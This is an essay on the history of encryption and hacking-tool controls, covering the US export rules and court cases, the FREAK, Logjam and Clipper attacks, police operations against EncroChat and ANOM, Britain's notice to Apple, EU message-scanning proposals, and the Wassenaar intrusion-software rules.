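Courts had to decide whether export controls on encryption restricted what people may say or regulated what a program does, whatever ideas it expresses. *Protecting the Core Values of the First Amendment* (Park, 1997) sets out both possibilities. The controls are very hard to justify under the US Constitution if they restrict speech, but much easier to defend if they regulate what a program does.

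Bernstein won in the trial court and then, in 1999, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. That rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules and asked the court to treat the dispute as over. Bernstein's victory therefore set no binding appellate precedent, and the government avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls.

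Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, sued in 1996 because he wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly a working device. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, which had since been revised, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version. It also accepted that national security could sometimes justify restricting code.

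These cases were about whether the rule was constitutional, so a court could uphold it or strike it down regardless of whether it kept encryption from bad actors.

### How the government relaxed the rules

President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's in late 1996. Some of the same officials moved with it, and industry expected little to change. The rules then loosened in steps:

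| Date | What American companies could export under the easier procedures |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Two approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1997–98 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop a system for recovering users' keys |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review |
| July 2000 | Most products to the European Union and nine other countries without a licence |

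The 1998 relaxation of the controls came too late to satisfy customers, who already wanted 128-bit keys and could use them at almost no extra cost. In July of that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had taken 56 hours to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key, using a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the government gave way, and the leaks in the controls were only one of them. The internet created a huge demand for encryption and made software hard to contain. Open-source programs had no single manufacturer for officials to regulate. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build good encryption into it. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees, and Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president,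 needed support from Silicon Valley.

The 2000 rules left some controls in place. They treated business customers differently from foreign governments and kept tighter limits on equipment for protecting large communications networks. Programmers could put open source code online if they notified the government.

Encryption remains on the Commerce Department's control list, but most consumer products and published source code can be exported almost anywhere. Since 2021, programmers who publish code based on standard ciphers have not had to notify the government. Companies still need licences to export to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and to sell some network equipment and code-breaking tools to many foreign governments. They must also submit certain products for review.

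### Foreign availability

Throughout the 1990s, companies tried to show that foreigners could already buy the kinds of encryption that the United States refused to sell them. From 1993 to 1997, the firm Trusted Information Systems kept a list of encryption products, which eventually included 656 from 29 foreign countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, updated the foreign part of the list to 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries. Britain made 139 of them and Germany made 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit government standard.

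The team found the 149 additional products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, so the true number was probably higher. But a list of products is weak evidence that they are good or that anyone uses them. The team could identify a strong cipher in only about a fifth of the listed products. The report states that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average, based on products that one of the partners had bought or downloaded, but it publishes no test results.

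The sponsors and some of the researchers also had a stake in the study's findings. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition against the controls, paid for part of the study. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP by then.

A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA three years earlier had been less favorable to industry's case. It found that American software still dominated world markets, and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. Customers could not tell the difference, so a foreign product with an impressive label could still take sales from a weaker but accurately labeled American one. The study also found that all the main producing countries controlled exports to some extent, but that American controls might have discouraged companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

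The German company Brokat provides better evidence that foreigners used the alternatives. American export rules kept strong encryption out of the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported, so Brokat sold German banks software that added it. Within four years Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the US government that Hoffman and colleagues quote.

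In 1996 the National Research Council published the most authoritative review of the policy, at the request of Congress. Of the 16 experts on the panel, 13 had security clearances. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* notes that they included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Many opponents of the controls expected such a group to side with the government.

The panel concluded instead that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and that the export rules were holding back strong encryption inside the United States. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit products easily. But it recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them, which limits the support it offers the slogan. Its members thought that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run, but that the government could still gain from a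 slower transition.

### The case for the controls

Officials had good reason to want that slower transition. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) quotes Ed Appel of the National Security Council, who warned that it would become "impossible for law enforcement to function" if unbreakable encryption were everywhere. In 2001, the U.S. Department of Commerce justified keeping some controls by saying that encryption made it harder to stop criminals and terrorists before they acted, and that hostile nations could use it for military purposes.

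Most American interception was aimed at other countries, although the public debate was largely about criminals. An agency listening to a busy satellite link has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each message. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when very few messages are encrypted, but when many are, the agency cannot pick out the interesting ones and its disks fill up. Even a weak cipher causes this problem once enough people use it.

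On this reasoning, the controls only had to keep strong encryption from becoming something ordinary people used by default, even if some foreign spies still got PGP. A few software companies had a lot of influence over that, because most people never change their browser's default settings. Netscape and Microsoft could not openly defy an American export rule.

By that measure the policy did quite well. Diffie and Landau, who strongly opposed it, judge that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. They wrote in 2000 that only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications was encrypted. The controls were not the only reason, since encryption was also difficult to build into large systems and was of little use until nearly everyone had it. But delay is useful to an intelligence agency, which can read a message today even if its target will buy a better cipher next year.

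The government also tried to get other countries to restrict their suppliers. In 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. This implied that members would control anything stronger. But each country applied the agreement at its own discretion. European governments also soon learned more about Echelon, an American and British system for intercepting commercial communications, and became keener to protect their own messages. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and close partners.

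### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Netscape designed the protocol that protects web traffic, now called TLS, while the controls were in force. An American server had to use strong encryption with American browsers and weak encryption with the versions available abroad. The protocol therefore let the browser and server agree on a cipher at the start of each connection, and the options included "export-grade" ciphers that limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed above because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key, and a 512-bit RSA key was already weak in the 1990s.

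The weak options stayed in the software for 15 years after companies stopped needing them. In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and at Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, which the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015). The attacker has to sit somewhere between the user and the website, for instance on a public wireless network. It works as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for normal encryption.
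2. The attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything that passes between them.

Factoring a key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing power. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it once and use it against every vulnerable visitor. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

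Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted the old ciphers. On 3 March, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates did, and a week later 6.5% did. Most of the exposed sites seem to have belonged to a few large companies that deliver web pages for others and could fix many sites at once. Among the million most popular domain names, the share started lower and fell more slowly, from 9.6% to 8.5%.

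Logjam, an attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, followed two months later. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the top million domains were open to it. The protocol itself failed to confirm which cipher the two sides had chosen, so this time the attack did not require a browser bug. The method relies on a large prime number, and most of the vulnerable servers used one of the same two primes. After a week of calculation for each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. David Adrian later told Threatpost that the share of vulnerable servers had fallen to about 1%.

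The scans counted servers that an attacker could have exploited, and we don't know how many people were harmed. The government had stopped requiring weak ciphers in 2000, so software makers share the blame for leaving them in place. Still, none of these servers would have had an export-grade cipher without the controls. Many of their users were Americans, whom the rules were supposed to protect, and some had been children when the government repealed the rules.

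### The dispute over what the 2000 victory achieved

Zimmermann remembers the end of the controls as "a triumph of activism". By 2021, he wrote, strong encryption had spread to browsers, banking and phones, and he had heard from people who credited PGP with saving lives, including during the evacuation of 8,000 civilians in Kosovo. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, accepted in a 2024 talk that 1999 had been a win in a narrow sense. But she argued that strong encryption allowed online commerce and corporate databases to grow as they did, and so helped bring about mass surveillance by companies.

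Bernstein, the plaintiff in the 1990s case, replied in the cr.yp.to blog post *The sins of the 90s* (2024) that online commerce was booming before the rules changed. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when 95% of encrypted web connections were limited to 512-bit RSA. Credit agencies and marketing firms were already compiling files on their customers in the 1960s. Facebook reached half a billion users in 2010, when connections to it were reportedly unencrypted.

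Bernstein's argument is more convincing, because Whittaker's explanation works only if the growth waited for strong encryption, and it did not. But his evidence also weakens the case against the controls. If customers and shops managed well enough with 512-bit keys, weak encryption harmed lawful users less in the 1990s than the controls' opponents feared. Bernstein himself writes that other flaws were often easier to exploit at the time, and that programming errors that let an attacker take over a computer were easy to find.

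By 2000, intelligence agencies had lost a legal means of keeping ciphers weak, but they still had money and mathematicians, and they could still read some encrypted traffic. A British presentation from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden, described a decade of NSA work on breaking internet encryption and said that large amounts of data were now readable. Adrian and colleagues estimate that a government could afford the calculations needed to break the 1,024-bit primes that many virtual private networks shared in 2015. They think the leaked documents are consistent with the NSA having done so.

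A year after the controls were relaxed, the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave their supporters the best chance to restore them. Within weeks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea. According to Diffie and Landau, there was no evidence that encryption had helped the hijackers avoid detection.

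### Which premises held

The second premise, that bad actors could get the technology anyway, was true for anyone who made an effort. Researchers had published the mathematics, so a competent programmer could write a strong cipher without buying anything. Copying a finished program cost nothing. A foreign government could use its own experts, a bank could buy from Brokat, and a criminal could download PGP. By contrast, the young men in Chicago waited and overpaid for a pistol, which can't be copied and which the supplier has to give up.

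The argument did not hold for the many people who made no effort to find better encryption. They used the weak encryption that came with their browsers, and some of their messages were worth reading. The large software companies were a chokepoint for these people, but not for anyone who went looking for a better cipher.

The third premise, that law-abiding people go without, was partly true. Americans could always use strong encryption within the United States, but many of the products they bought didn't include it because the manufacturers obeyed the export rules. This didn't harm people who knew about PGP, but those who relied on the default settings were less secure and usually didn't know it.

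The fourth premise, that people needed the technology for defence, is stronger for encryption than for almost anything else in this debate. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had defended the government's plan to hold copies of users' keys, begins *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* with a list of encryption's uses, which include protecting trade secrets from spies, personal records from intruders and diplomatic messages from foreign governments. Encrypting a message may help someone hide a crime, but it does not give him a way to break into a house or computer.

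Ransomware is the main exception. Criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, which strong public-key ciphers make possible. Victims need good backups to recover their files without paying. Export controls would have been a poor defence even in 1995, because the criminals need only a few pages of published mathematics.

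## Police access to encrypted messages and the phones sold to criminals

While its export rules were keeping strong encryption out of many ordinary products, the US government also tried letting everyone have strong encryption as long as it kept a way to read the messages. Police forces in several countries have asked for some version of this ever since. Like people who use the slogan, their opponents predict that criminals will move to products whose messages the police can't read, while law-abiding people will be left with products whose messages they can.

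The bad actors here are criminals, such as drug traffickers and people who share images of child abuse. The defenders are the people and companies that rely on encryption to protect their messages and files from thieves and spies.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the "Clipper chip", an encryption chip for telephones that used key escrow, in which the authorities hold a copy of the key. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, later described the chip in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Manufacturers were meant to fit the chip in place of one for the 56-bit government standard. It used a new NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which gave about 17 million times as many possible keys.

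A call between two Clipper phones worked like this:

1. The phones agreed on a new key for that call.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the call's key with its own permanent "unit key", which the government also held.
3. The chip sent this encrypted copy ahead of the conversation, together with its serial number and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors). The whole package was called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
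4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.

Police needed a warrant to listen to a call. Two agencies each held part of the unit key, according to a press report that Koontz (1994) forwarded to a mailing list. With both parts, the police could decrypt the copy of the call's key, then use that key to decrypt the call.

Blaze found a flaw in the fourth step, which he published in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The checksum was only 16 bits, so it had 65,536 possible values, and the receiving chip had no other check for fake access fields. A user could feed random fields to his own chip until one passed, then send that one. The call would be as well encrypted as any other, but the police would recover a useless key. Blaze used a prototype card that plugged into a computer, as his colleague Steven Bellovin explained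 in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994). Finding a fake took about 42 minutes on average, which was too long for a phone call but practical for email.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had worked on the chip with the NSA, replied that the design had met its basic objective. NIST (1994) argued that the chip was still the only technology that both gave users very secure communications and let police carry out lawful wiretaps. Blaze's trick did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, so honest users were as secure as before.

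But the scheme was also, according to the same reply, "strictly voluntary" for private companies and individuals, which was a bigger problem than the checksum. A criminal could avoid Clipper without Blaze's trick by buying a different product or encrypting his messages with PGP. The plan could work only if Clipper became so common that criminals used it without thinking, but customers had little reason to choose it. It required a special chip, and its cipher was secret, so outside experts could not check it freely. Foreign buyers were also unlikely to want a phone that the US government could unlock. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the idea after hearing what it was. Few people bought the phones, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

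### "Keys Under Doormats" and the argument from defaults

The dispute returned in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt the contents of phones by default. James Comey, the director of the FBI, warned that the police were "going dark". Messaging companies were also adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. The company running the service can't read the messages, even if a court orders it to.

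Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau, answered the FBI in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015). They argued that any entrance built for the police is also a weakness that thieves and foreign spies can use. Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so someone who breaks into a phone next month cannot decrypt messages intercepted today. To guarantee police access, these systems would have to keep those keys or create another key that opens everything. Whoever holds such keys becomes a target for intelligence services around the world. Systems for police access are also hard to build without mistakes, as Clipper had shown. And if a company can unlock messages for the American police, other governments will demand the same.

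This argument is about what defenders lose, so it would hold even if every criminal kept using services whose messages police could read.

Intruders have used access built for the police. In 2004 and 2005 someone turned on the wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024 the FBI said that Chinese hackers inside American telephone companies had copied information the companies had collected under court orders. US officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Both cases involved telephone wiretaps rather than stored keys, but they are good evidence that a foreign government will look for this kind of access.

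Police and officials answer the slogan by saying that most offenders use whatever came with the phone or whatever their friends use, though they accept that a careful criminal can find a product they can't read. Reports of child abuse images support this claim. In 2023 an American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received 36 million reports, mostly from technology companies. More than 29 million came from Facebook and Instagram, which openly searched for such images, so a careful offender would have avoided both services.

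Not all of those reports concern dangerous people. When Facebook examined 150 accounts it had reported in 2020 and 2021, it judged that more than three-quarters of the users had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared an image out of outrage or as a bad joke. But even a small fraction of 29 million reports would include many offenders who made no effort to hide from a search they could have read about.

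### The 2016 survey of encryption products

If the United States required access to encrypted messages, a criminal who made the effort to avoid this would need a product from another country. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) counted the available products in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, which they modelled on the 1999 survey that had found 805 foreign products.

The survey identified 865 encryption products from 55 countries, of which 546, or 63%, came from outside the United States. Germany made the most foreign products, with 112. About a third of the foreign products were open source, so anyone could copy the code and keep using it if the supplier disappeared. Very few products from the 1999 list were still on sale, according to Harvard's summary of the survey, so the foreign industry had survived even though nearly all its products had been replaced.

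Schneier reached the slogan's conclusion in *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries*, saying that criminals and terrorists would switch to foreign alternatives and that innocent users "who don't know enough" to do the same would be most affected.

The survey is strong evidence that criminals could switch, but it does little to show that they would. Like its predecessor, it counted products without measuring how many people used them or testing how secure they were. Switching is also harder for messaging than for file encryption, because a drug dealer can encrypt his own financial records with any program but can only send messages to customers who have the same app. Schneier's remark about innocent users who don't know enough also applies to many criminals.

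### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

Some criminals went further than installing a foreign app and bought phones modified to exchange encrypted messages with each other. EncroChat, a company based in Europe, sold them for around €1,000 each, plus a subscription, according to Security Affairs. The owner could wipe the phone by entering a special code. French police opened an investigation in 2017 after they kept finding the phones during operations against organised crime. OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023) describes organised criminals as the phones' main users.

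The police got EncroChat users' messages without breaking the cipher. They found the company's servers in northern France and, in the spring of 2020, used them to send the phones software that copied the messages stored on each device. Investigators read the messages for more than two months before the company noticed. In June it told customers to throw their phones away.

Many of those customers moved to Sky ECC, a similar service from a Canadian company. Belgian, Dutch and French police were already investigating it, and by February 2021 they could read messages as people sent them. Police carried out raids in March. The company denied that it had set out to serve criminals.

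The FBI ran the third service itself. In 2018 it had shut down Phantom Secure, another Canadian seller of encrypted phones. A man who had distributed such phones to criminals offered the FBI a new one he was developing, called ANOM, in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had him add a hidden feature that sent them a readable copy of every message. He then supplied about 50 phones to distributors in Australia whom criminals already trusted. According to an FBI affidavit, ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users before the police raided Sky ECC to about 9,000 within a few months of the raids.

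| Service | Users | What police obtained | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | More than 60,000 | Over 115 million conversations | 6,558 by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000, of whom police monitored 70,000 | Hundreds of millions of messages | 48 in Belgium on the first day of raids, and many more later |
| ANOM | More than 12,000 phones | 27 million messages | More than 800 by June 2021 |

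The EncroChat figures come from Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, and the others come from 2021 announcements by the police forces and Europol. The arrest totals can't be compared, because the agencies counted them after very different lengths of time. EncroChat's total equals about 11% of its users, although some of the people arrested may never have owned one of its phones. The Hacker News (2023) reported that courts had sentenced EncroChat suspects to a total of 7,134 years in prison by 2023.

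These cases support the slogan's second premise for serious criminals. Tens of thousands of them paid a high price for a phone that did little besides send messages, and when the police closed one service, many moved to another within months. No law had pushed them to buy these phones, since WhatsApp and Signal already offered strong end-to-end encryption for free. Criminals who leave an ordinary service even though the police can't read its messages would surely leave one whose messages the police could read.

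But using special phones made criminals easier to catch. Chicago's handgun market was small, so buyers had trouble finding a gun. The market for criminals' phones was small too, but its customers all depended on a few companies, each with servers that sent software to all its phones. Police who got into those servers could reach every customer. Few of the customers were innocent, which made such an operation easier to justify. Defence lawyers have challenged the EncroChat evidence in several countries, partly because France kept its method secret, but a court would find it much harder to approve the same operation against WhatsApp's two billion users.

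The police read an enormous number of criminals' messages without requiring any ordinary company to weaken its product. This undermines the claim that police are helpless without such a requirement. It also undermines the slogan's assumption that outlaws will keep the technology and benefit from it. A requirement might even have made the operations harder, because if journalists, lawyers and worried businesspeople had also started buying the special phones, the police would have had a weaker case for reading every message.

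Criminals have adapted since then. When police took over another service, Ghost, in 2024, Europol said earlier operations had split up the market and criminals were spreading their messages over smaller services, some custom-built. A gang can also use open-source software with no company behind it, and the police would then have to break into the gang's phones one at a time.

### Britain's demand to Apple

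Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a "technical capability notice", which can require it to change its service so that the authorities can access users' data. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. In January 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, gave Apple a notice, and the Washington Post reported it in February.

The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open the account for anyone, according to The Record. FIPR (2025), a British think tank on internet policy, says the notice covered Apple's customers worldwide. Computer Weekly reported, citing a tribunal document, that the notice applied to all iCloud data, not only to accounts with the extra protection. However,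 the document was based on "assumed facts" that neither side had to prove.

Apple refused to build a backdoor and instead withdrew the setting, Advanced Data Protection, in Britain. The slogan nearly fits this case. Apple obeyed the law to the extent that it stopped offering the product, its British customers lost some protection against hackers, and a British criminal could still encrypt his files with a free program before uploading them. The argument from defaults is also weak here, because Advanced Data Protection is off unless the user turns it on, so the typical careless offender never had it. Someone who did turn it on is more likely than most to look for a replacement.

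The American government objected too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September.

Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026, after the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, had dismissed its first because circumstances had changed. The Home Office still would not say whether any notice existed. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled on 19 November that confirming its existence would not harm national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers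 about the notice. Its contents remain secret for now.

The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the government can't use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers, Stanciuc reports. A government spokesperson said in response to the ruling that Apple had helped the police pursue criminals for years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. If so, the police were already getting useful evidence from the accounts of people who had left the setting off.

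### The European Union's proposals on scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order a messaging company to scan its users' messages for abuse images and for signs that an adult was grooming a child. The orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, whose operators can't read the messages, so the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before encryption.

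Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes the dispute over this plan. The European Parliament voted to exempt encrypted messages in November 2023. The member states could not agree, and in October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing their talks, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. Instead, the law would make permanent a temporary 2021 rule that let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament rejected an extension of the temporary rule by 307 votes to 306, so the rule expired on 3 April 2026, while talks on the permanent law were still under way.

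A new temporary regulation followed in July and lasts until April 2028. It does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains. An offender can legally avoid the scanning by installing Signal, which is free. The figures from Facebook and Instagram suggest that many won't do this, which is why child-protection groups still value voluntary scanning.

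The negotiations over a permanent law are mainly about who may be searched. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects and only with a judge's permission, but the Commission and the member states disagree (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). At least nine governments want to let companies search all their users for known images, new images and grooming.

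TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning* describes an open letter supporting Parliament's position. Companies find known abuse images by comparing a numerical fingerprint of each picture with a list. The scientists say that offenders can easily evade this check and that it can lead to false accusations. They also say nobody can build a system that detects new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. At an error rate of 2%, a service that checked 100 million innocent pictures a day would flag two million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, calls such objections misconceptions about how detection works, and says there is too much abuse material for searches of individual suspects to be enough.

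The exemption for encrypted messages was still at risk in late 2026. The negotiators had provisionally agreed on it by June, but on 2 December Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on a leaked Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection from the text. Ireland was by then chairing the member states' talks. The negotiators planned to hold their final meeting on 8 December.

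## Export controls on hacking tools since 2013

French police could read EncroChat's messages because they found a way into its servers and phones. Anyone who breaks into a system needs a weakness in it, and people argued about whether to publish such weaknesses long before computers existed.

At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, rival locksmiths tried to pick each other's best locks, usually in front of a crowd. According to Churchill's *Spectacles of Security*, the most celebrated was Alfred Hobbs, who was there to represent an American lockmaker. He picked locks made by Bramah and Chubb, and some people worried that discussing such feats openly would teach burglars. Tomlinson (1853) called this a fallacy in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, because rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". He argued that owners needed to hear about a weakness too,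 since dishonest people would be the first to use it.

Price complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". But he also pointed out that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and that fortunately very few people knew. This is a problem for Tomlinson's argument, because information can be public for years without most criminals using it. Similarly, most people in the 1990s never looked for a better cipher than the one in their browser.

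A software company can repair every copy of its product with an update, while the owner of a bad lock has to buy another. But an attacker can use one published software flaw against thousands of computers before their owners install the update. Many researchers therefore warn the manufacturer privately and publish later, often after 90 days. They usually have to prove that the flaw is real, and the best proof is an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, compared a flaw without an exploit to a claim in physics without an experiment. A rule against exploits can therefore also hinder these private warnings.

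### The 2013 entry on "intrusion software"

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western spyware against dissidents. The campaign group Privacy International and others pressed the British government to restrict the trade (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had agreed limits on encryption exports in 1998, to add "intrusion software" to its list of controlled goods. Its members, then numbering 41, must all agree to changes to the list, but each writes and enforces its own rules.

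The bad actors in this case are governments that spy on dissidents and journalists. The defenders are the researchers and companies that find flaws and respond to attacks.

Software had to pass two tests to fall within the definition:

1. Someone designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

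Spyware on a phone passes both, but the spyware itself needed no licence. The drafters seem to have wanted researchers to be able to share malware samples, so they controlled three related things instead. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a paper for the digital-rights group Access, Anderson matched them to the catalogues of two European spyware companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team. The table's last column shows which defenders had reason to worry.

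| What needed a licence | What it was aimed at | What else it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | Hacking Team's Network Injector, which infects a target over a network | Equipment for testing a client's defences |
| Software for the same purposes | The console from which a customer runs the spyware | Testing software, and attackers' control programs that investigators share |
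| Technology for developing intrusion software | Technical help for a government setting up spyware | Private reports of a flaw and how to exploit it |

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Both the testers and spyware customers need software that gets an exploit past a target's defences.

Investigators had a similar problem with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. To shut one down, teams in several countries may need to exchange the criminals' control software, which is software for communicating with intrusion software. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling reports of security flaws, wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that paperwork could have delayed the response to the 2017 WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

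The third entry exempted information in the public domain, so a researcher needed no licence to post a flaw online, where any criminal could read it, but might need one to warn a foreign manufacturer in private. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, described a student who could not publish his dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear.

Critics and defenders of the entry also disagreed about whether it covered ordinary security products. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the entry covered Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to patch and monitor running software, and BlackIce, an early personal firewall, both of which change the normal course of a program. Anderson listed BlackIce among the things the entry did not cover, along with Metasploit, a widely available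 testing tool, and private research into flaws.

Anderson's reading of BlackIce is the better one. Altering a program meets only the entry's second test. The first requires that software be designed to hide from antivirus software or defeat a computer's protections, and firewalls are not designed mainly for either. However, his defence of the entry as "narrowly-tailored" depended on officials interpreting it narrowly. He advised them not to use it to regulate exploits or the market in software flaws, but American officials proposed rules that came close to doing so.

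### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau stated that the controls covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws the manufacturer didn't yet know about, which are the flaws researchers most need to report.

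The draft also removed exemptions that would have covered many products on general sale. A company might need a licence to show an exploit to an employee who was a foreign national. The bureau expected to reduce the burden by issuing broad licences to trusted exporters, and it asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research.

Almost 300 comments arrived, many of them saying that it would. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) reports that Google called the draft dangerously broad and vague. Security companies formed a coalition against it. Some human-rights groups had campaigned for the original entry, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation had sided with the industry. But Hinck writes that human-rights groups joined the industry in opposing the American draft, which suggests that many objected to the wording rather than to any control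 on spyware.

The department withdrew the draft. Instead of writing a narrower one, it decided to seek a change to the international text, which meant persuading 40 other governments. In a March 2016 letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed deleting the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members did not agree that year.

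### The repair

Moussouris was one of two outside experts who helped the negotiators from June 2016. By her account, the other members had already put the 2013 controls into their national rules, so the Americans were asking them to reopen a settled question. In December 2017 they accepted three changes, which the Federal Register (2021) lists:

- The entries on equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than operating or communicating with it.
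- People could exchange technology without a licence to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- Products that only deliver basic software updates were exempt.

The second change fixed the problem of private warnings by taking into account why people were exchanging the information, whereas the original text had considered only what the software did. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, had argued that judging software by its technical properties alone could not work. In a 2014 paper, he, Capelis and others had proposed controlling software for "exfiltration" instead, which secretly sends out a user's data without informed permission. That comes closer to what is wrong with spyware, but a program that a tester runs with the client's permission may be identical to one that a spy runs without it, so officials would still have had to ask about the customer.

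The new text kept the broad definition of intrusion software. Hinck doubted that the revision protected legitimate tools used for purposes other than reporting flaws or responding to incidents.

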